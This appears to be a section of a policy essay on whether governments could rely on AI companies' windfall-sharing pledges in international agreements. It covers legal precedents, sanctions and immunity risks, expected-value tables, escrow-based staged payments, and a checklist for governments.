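Donors seem to keep pledges most reliably when the pledge leaves them few decisions to make. Buffett's yearly gifts to the Gates Foundation are the clearest example, although the Giving Pledge didn't require them. He fixed the number of shares and the yearly percentage, and he required the foundation to spend each gift by the following year, on top of its legal minimum. He kept to the schedule for almost two decades. But he had left himself free to decide where the rest of his estate would go after his death, and in 2024 he redirected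 it from the Gates Foundation to a trust that his children will run.

Weak promises can still produce a lot of money. The 2010 signers of the Giving Pledge have given $206 billion without any contract, and Google gives more now than when it first made its promise. But they could choose when to give, whom to give to and often how to count what they gave. That may be acceptable for ordinary charity, but it is a serious problem if people who have lost their wages to AI need a payment in a particular year.

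These cases can't show that contracts cause people to pay. Founders who sign a binding commitment probably care more about giving than founders who don't, and Buffett might have given as much without a schedule. Five well-known cases are also a poor sample, because promises that companies forgot leave few records.

A bigger limitation is that these pledges involved much smaller sums. In the 2020 windfall example, a single company owes $488 billion every year, more than twice what all the 2010 signers have given in total. A company that owes hundreds of billions has far more reason to spend years in court than someone who owes a few million dollars from the sale of a start-up. Moderna, the closest of the five to that situation, narrowed its promise once the patents had become valuable. OpenAI likewise removed its cap on investors' returns before it had cost them anything.

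Founders Pledge could provide better evidence fairly cheaply, because it knows which members have sold their companies, how much they agreed to give and how much they have paid. If it published those totals by size of sale, outsiders could see whether founders who make a billion dollars fulfill their contracts as often as those who make a million.

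## Whether governments could rely on a pledge in an international agreement

If a government limits its own AI industry in return for a share of someone else's profits and the money never comes, it is left poorer, unlike a charity that never receives a pledged gift. No scheme announced by OpenAI or Anthropic offers a foreign government such a deal, but researchers have proposed several treaties that depend on one.

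### The bargain between states

In these proposals, some states accept limits on building frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), and the states whose companies keep building it share the gains with them. The limits might cap the size of training runs, set safety rules for data centres, or restrict chip sales to countries outside the agreement. A relying state is a country that gives something up in exchange for a promised share of AI gains.

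*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives two ways to think about sharing the gains from AI. One is fairness, since everyone bears some of the risk and so should get some of the benefit. The other is as payment in a deal, as in many international agreements. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, countries are, roughly speaking, paid for the use of their genetic resources. While a gift can be vague without doing much harm, a payment in a deal has to be firm enough to justify what the other side gives up.

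*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a deal modelled on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 plan for spreading civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. Although O'Keefe was the lead author of the Windfall Clause report, this proposal puts the duty to share on states rather than companies. States that gain most from AI would owe contributions, especially to members in the Global South. Companies would have to obey their own governments' safety rules but would owe foreign governments nothing directly.

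Besides cash, the benefits O'Keefe suggests include cheap access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, and reserved computing capacity. He thinks recipient countries should say which they want, partly because similar nuclear programmes disappointed many recipients.

A member that broke the safety rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so expulsion is a serious threat to a poor country. But a poor country has nothing comparable to withhold if a rich member stops paying.

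In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe how AI labs and chip makers could set aside part of their profits and pass it on directly or through an intermediary, with the Windfall Clause as one model. But they doubt that companies have a strong enough reason to do this voluntarily on a large scale. Governments could instead tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, or a public body could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people abroad.

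Other proposals rely less on money. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a joint project, created by treaty, whose member states would share the benefits of its research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only states with certified regulation could import advanced chips, so access to chips would be the main reason to join. A corporate pledge could add to either arrangement, but neither depends on one.

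### Why a company's promise is weak payment

A pledge to benefit everyone gives governments no reason to sign an agreement limiting AI. If a company has already promised equal payments to every person on Earth, a country's citizens will get the money whether or not their government accepts the limits. To be an incentive, the money has to be conditional on joining, as Dennis and colleagues suggest for AI benefits.

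Limiting payments to people in countries that join the agreement conflicts with the usual moral argument for sharing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, regardless of nationality or contribution. By that argument, a family in a country whose rulers refused to sign has as strong a claim as a family in a country that signed. A company could pay a basic amount to everyone and add more for people in member countries, but only the extra amount would encourage governments to join.

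The company also isn't a party to the treaty, and its contracts don't bind its government. In 1933 Iran gave the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company the right to extract its oil. Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, and Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice (*Anglo-Iranian Oil Co*, 1952). According to *Anglo-Iranian Oil Company v Idemitsu Kosan Kabushiki Kaisha*, a Japanese case about the same dispute, the international court dismissed Britain's case because it held that the oil agreement was a private contract between a government and a foreign company. Similarly, if an American AI company promised money to Kenya, the contract alone would give Kenya no claim against the United States.

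The company's host state can stop the money by taxing the profits before the company pays anyone else, forbidding the payment, or taking over the company. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, but this protects a company's shareholders better than people who have contracts with it. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel maker's output, including steel that a firm, Omnia, had a contract to buy cheaply. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. If the United States nationalised an AI company, a distributor with a windfall contract could also be owed nothing.

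Timing makes a pledge even harder to rely on, because the state accepts limits now and gets paid years later, if ever. By then its engineers may have moved abroad, and it will have less to bargain with. Bostrom (2025) gives a precedent in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Britain helped the United States build the atomic bomb under agreements that promised full cooperation after the war, unless both countries decided otherwise. After the project succeeded, Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

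An AI windfall could create the same temptation on a larger scale. A company would owe the most when AI had made its host state very rich and powerful, and other countries would then find it hardest to punish the host for keeping the money.

### When a public statement binds a government

A government can sometimes bind itself by making a public promise. In the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), Australia sought to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. While the case was under way, French leaders said publicly that they would stop. The court held that a state's public declaration is binding if the state intends to be bound. The promise can be spoken or written, and no other country has to accept it or give anything in return.

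This rule covers only states. The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted guiding principles on the subject that apply to "unilateral declarations of States". A chief executive who promises to share AI profits with the world creates no obligation under this rule. Ordinary contract law may even leave a company free to withdraw a public promise, as Moderna's patent pledge showed.

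The host state could use the rule, however. An American president, for example, could publicly promise that the United States would not tax, block or seize payments under a particular pledge. The promise would need careful wording, because the International Court of Justice reads statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom. France's promise covered only nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and France went on testing underground. A state relying on the promise would also need a court that could hear its complaint. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so an agreement would have to give that court, or another tribunal, the power to decide disputes about the pledge.

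### What the promise is worth to a country of 50 million

If a company owed $488 billion in a year, as in the 2020 example, and divided it equally among 8.2 billion people, a country of 50 million would receive about $3 billion. That is more than 2% of Kenya's annual output but less than 0.2% of South Korea's, although the two countries have similar populations.

The country has to allow for the chance that no windfall happens and the chance that the money never arrives:

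value of the promise = payment × chance of a windfall × chance of being paid

With a 10% chance of a windfall and a 50% chance of being paid, the promise is worth about $150 million a year, or $3 per person. A 50% chance of being paid isn't especially pessimistic. If the company honouring the pledge, the host state letting the money out, and the distributor passing it on each have an 80% chance, the combined chance is 51%.

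| Chance of a windfall | 25% chance of payment | 50% chance of payment | 90% chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7 million a year | $15 million a year | $27 million a year |
| 10% | $74 million a year | $150 million a year | $270 million a year |
| 50% | $370 million a year | $740 million a year | $1.3 billion a year |

These figures don't account for the delay before payments start. If payments couldn't start for twenty years and the government discounted future money at 5% a year, the first $150 million would be worth about $56 million today. But a dollar might be worth more to the country in a year when AI had eliminated many of its export jobs, so the promise has some value as insurance.

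Suppose the limits would cost the country $200 million a year in lost investment and enforcement. It should refuse a promise worth $150 million to it. But a company that fully intends to pay would put the cost of the same promise at $300 million a year, because it sees a 10% chance of having to pay $3 billion. The country values the promise less because it doubts that the money will arrive. Paying in advance removes that doubt, so both can gain.

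| Offer | Expected yearly cost to the company | Yearly value to the country | Country's gain or loss after the cost of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion a year if there is a windfall | $300 million | $150 million | Loses $50 million |
| $150 million a year in advance, plus $1.5 billion a year if there is a windfall | $300 million | $225 million | Gains $25 million |
| $250 million a year in advance | $250 million | $250 million | Gains $50 million |

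The second offer costs the company no more than the original promise, and the third costs less. But the country should accept either the second or the third and refuse the first.

Payments in advance would be hard to fund. Paying $250 million a year to a country of 50 million comes to $5 per person. The same offer to everyone outside the United States would cost about $39 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The payments would therefore have to go to selected countries or come partly from governments, whose offers so far have been small. Dennis and colleagues note that a US partnership on AI in developing countries had pledged $100 million in total. That is less than the doubtful promise is worth to this one country in a single year.

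### A guarantee from the host state

The most direct protection is a promise from the host state. In a treaty, the United States could agree not to tax, block or seize payments under a pledge, and perhaps to make up any shortfall. Congress could then put the same terms into a statute, so that American officials and courts would have to apply them.

But a later Congress could undo both. Under the last-in-time rule, a new statute overrides an earlier treaty in US courts. Some treaties also have no effect in those courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. As Bostrom points out, this can leave the other country with no remedy in the United States.

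His example of a broken treaty shows how slow a remedy can be. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Sioux exclusive rights to the Black Hills of South Dakota, but seized the land less than ten years later, after gold was discovered. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of about $100 million. The Sioux still refuse the money because they want the land back.

State immunity limits what a state that relied on a pledge can do in its own courts, which don't normally judge another country's government unless the case concerns commercial dealings or that government has consented. Taxing a company and blocking its payments are acts of government, so a Kenyan court probably couldn't hear a claim against the United States for doing either. Governments are also immune in their own courts unless they waive that immunity. The American court that hears most large money claims against the government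 can't decide claims based on a treaty unless Congress allows it.

A good guarantee would therefore include a waiver of immunity and a named tribunal. It would be stronger if the United States also signed a contract with the state relying on the guarantee. In 1996 the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking contracts with savings banks after Congress changed the rules those contracts depended on. Congress could still change the law, but the government might have to pay damages.

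Getting such a guarantee would be hard. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, and a promise to cover the shortfall could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Rich countries also have a poor record on smaller promises. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

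### Conditions in a licence

The host state could also require AI companies to honour their pledges as a condition of a licence to train frontier models or export chips. A regulator could suspend the licence of a company that didn't pay, which would be much quicker than a lawsuit. The state could apply the same condition to companies that had never made a pledge.

However, the host state can drop the condition as easily as it imposed it. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule, due to take effect on 15 May, that sorted every country into one of three groups for access to advanced AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that by early May a new administration intended to repeal the rule, and on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding it. A country that had accepted limits on AI to get into a better group would have lost the benefit before the rule took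 effect.

States that rely on a pledge can issue licences of their own. A group of them could require any company that sells AI to their citizens to pay what it has pledged. The host state couldn't repeal this condition, though it could retaliate with tariffs. The condition would work best if a large group of countries imposed it, because a company could afford to leave one small market. That country's people would then lose the product as well as the money.

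### A contract with an international body

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that one strength of their clause may be that it needs no government action at first. A company could sign its pledge with an international body that distributes the money. The contract could list the amount due to each state relying on the pledge and send disputes to arbitration. Because most countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards, the body could pursue the company's bank accounts, data centres and customer payments in many places at once.

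Unlike the host state, a private company has no immunity from lawsuits. But many international bodies do, so if one distributed the money, a relying state could be unable to sue it for mishandling that state's share. The contract should let each relying state bring its own claim against the company, and the distributing body should agree in advance to arbitrate complaints against itself.

Arbitration can't force the host state to let the money leave the country unless the host has also agreed to take part. Even then, the relying state could win its case and have trouble collecting, because a state that accepts arbitration usually keeps its immunity from seizure for embassies, military property and central bank reserves. The relying state might have to search for the host's commercial property instead.

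Sanctions are a more likely obstacle than seizure. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the US president declare an emergency and freeze property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. If the president banned payments to a state that was relying on the pledge, an American company would have to obey, and it would have a good excuse for not performing the contract.

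The sanctions might have nothing to do with AI. After the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that the Afghan central bank held in New York. A state relying on the pledge could follow every limit on AI for a decade and then lose its payments to sanctions after a coup. The treaty could exempt pledged payments from sanctions, or require the distributor to hold them safely and pay them later. Payments made directly to individuals might be more likely to get an exemption than payments to their government.

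### Shares held in trust abroad

The company could instead transfer shares at the start to an independent trust in another country, with the citizens of the relying states as beneficiaries. The trust would then hold property rather than a promise. Bostrom thinks property rights may protect foreigners better than treaties do, because the Fifth Amendment requires due process and fair compensation, and foreign shareholders can sue in US courts.

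This is an advantage over the cash contract that failed to protect Omnia. But moving a trust to Switzerland doesn't move everything it owns. Under Delaware law, shares in a Delaware company are located in Delaware for most legal purposes, wherever their owner lives. The president could freeze the trust's interest in them, and the company would have to stop paying dividends to the trust.

The host state can also limit who buys shares. A US government committee reviews foreign investment and can block a controlling stake, or sometimes a large minority stake. It can also restrict foreign investors' voting rights and access to information. Non-voting shares would raise fewer security concerns but give the trust less protection.

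Taxes are another risk. The United States generally exempts foreign governments from tax on dividends from small, passive shareholdings. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have ended this exemption for countries whose taxes it defined as unfair. Congress removed that part before the bill became law, but the attempt shows the exemption isn't secure.

The trust could reduce all of these risks by selling some shares every year and buying assets in other countries, though it would then gain less from a windfall. The size of the pledge is also a problem. If Anthropic divided the 5% of its shares meant for its Public Benefit Fund equally among everyone in the world, a country of 50 million people would get shares worth about $460 million at the listing price. This would cover the cost of the limits in the earlier example for a little over two years.

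Bostrom also suggests stronger physical safeguards. A company could place data centres in several countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its side of the deal. It could also build its American data centres to shut down unless enough foreign governments kept sending electronic approval. The United States would be very unlikely to let foreign governments shut down its most valuable technology. A shutdown would also halt the profits that those governments were waiting to share.

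### Payments that follow each step of restraint

A safer arrangement divides the bargain into small exchanges, so that neither side is ever far ahead of the other.

| Stage | The relying state | The company or host state |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Declares its large data centres | Puts the first year's payment into escrow, an account held by a neutral party |
| First year | Allows no training run above an agreed size | Lets the neutral party release the money once inspectors confirm this |
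| Each later year | Renews the limit for one more year | Pays into escrow before the renewal |
| A windfall | Keeps the limit while payments continue | Adds the larger amount set by the windfall function |

If the payments stop, the state relying on them loses at most about a year of work on AI, which would cost it $200 million in the earlier example. If it had instead accepted a twenty-year limit in return for a payment at the end, it would have given up $4 billion before finding out whether the other side would pay.

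Hostile governments have used escrow successfully. In January 1981 the United States agreed to release frozen Iranian money in return for 52 American hostages. It moved about $8 billion into an escrow account at the Bank of England, which released none of it until Algeria confirmed that the hostages had left Iran. The two countries also set up a tribunal in The Hague to decide financial claims. Iran kept a separate fund in a Dutch bank to pay Americans who won their claims, and had promised to refill it when the balance ran low. Neither side had to trust the other very much, because neutral banks already held the money.

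Limits on AI are harder to exchange in this way. Anyone could see whether the hostages were free, but O'Keefe says nobody yet knows whether inspectors can verify AI limits at an acceptable cost. Some restraint is also hard to reverse, even when the treaty allows it. A country that pauses for one year can restart its data centres, but it may not get its best researchers back.

Advance payments also create risks for the payer. A government might start an AI programme mainly so that somebody would pay it to stop. It might also take several payments and then withdraw. O'Keefe worries particularly about a country that leaves the agreement but keeps shared chips or a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Money is less dangerous, but a country could spend it on chips, so the agreement would still need export controls.

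### What money can't replace

Many governments want AI for reasons that no payment would address. They may fear that a rival will use it for weapons or surveillance, or that a foreign company will one day control their hospitals and power grids. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that relies on foreign AI could face threats to cut off access unless it changes its policies. They also point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose limits made the world safer but left a lasting inequality that non-nuclear states increasingly resent.

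Gabriel and Kasirzadeh likewise treat a claim to benefit from technology as separate from a right to help govern it. A country could receive $3 billion a year and still have no say in whether an American company released a dangerous model. A seat on the board that distributes the money wouldn't solve this, because that board has no power over the technology.

This objection is decisive for the strongest competitors. Bostrom argues that letting foreign governments buy shares in American AI companies could make them a little less eager to race, but accepts that it wouldn't now make rivals such as China abandon their own projects. China would want security guarantees, a share of control, or proof that the United States was accepting limits too. The United Arab Emirates, which is also trying to build frontier AI, already has plenty of money.

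Money is more likely to win cooperation from countries that couldn't compete anyway. Leading labs are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, so a country with Kenya's income gives up very little by promising not to build a rival to them. Its cooperation is still useful, because it could refuse to host a lab trying to escape regulation elsewhere, stop traders from re-exporting restricted chips, and vote for common safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also presents benefit-sharing as an incentive mainly for states that aren't at the forefront of AI. If cooperating costs such a country $50 million a year, even a doubtful promise worth $150 million should persuade it.

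Countries in between would probably want something besides cash. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States help other countries get useful AI applications, so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international collaborative that would give states legitimate access to powerful AI. Access is useful immediately, but the provider can withdraw it at any time. Cash or shares a country already holds would give it some protection if that happened.

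### Checks before a government signs

A government that is considering such an agreement could work through these checks in order:

1. Compare the offer with what its citizens would receive if it refused to sign, and count only the difference.
2. Make sure that the companies likely to earn the profits have signed, including chip makers and cloud providers as well as AI labs.
3. List every way the host state could stop the money, and find out whether each would take a presidential order, a new statute or a change to the Constitution.
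4. Estimate the chance of a windfall and the chance of being paid separately, then see whether the deal is still worthwhile if both are half as high.
5. Add up the cash and assets that will be outside the host state's reach by the time the limits become hard to reverse.
6. Confirm that it can bring its own claim before a tribunal that the company and the host state have both accepted, and that the company has enough property abroad to pay an award.
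7. Find out what happens to its share if the host state imposes sanctions for an unrelated reason.
8. Insist on the right to lift its own limits as soon as a payment is late, and keep enough engineers and computing power to make use of that right.
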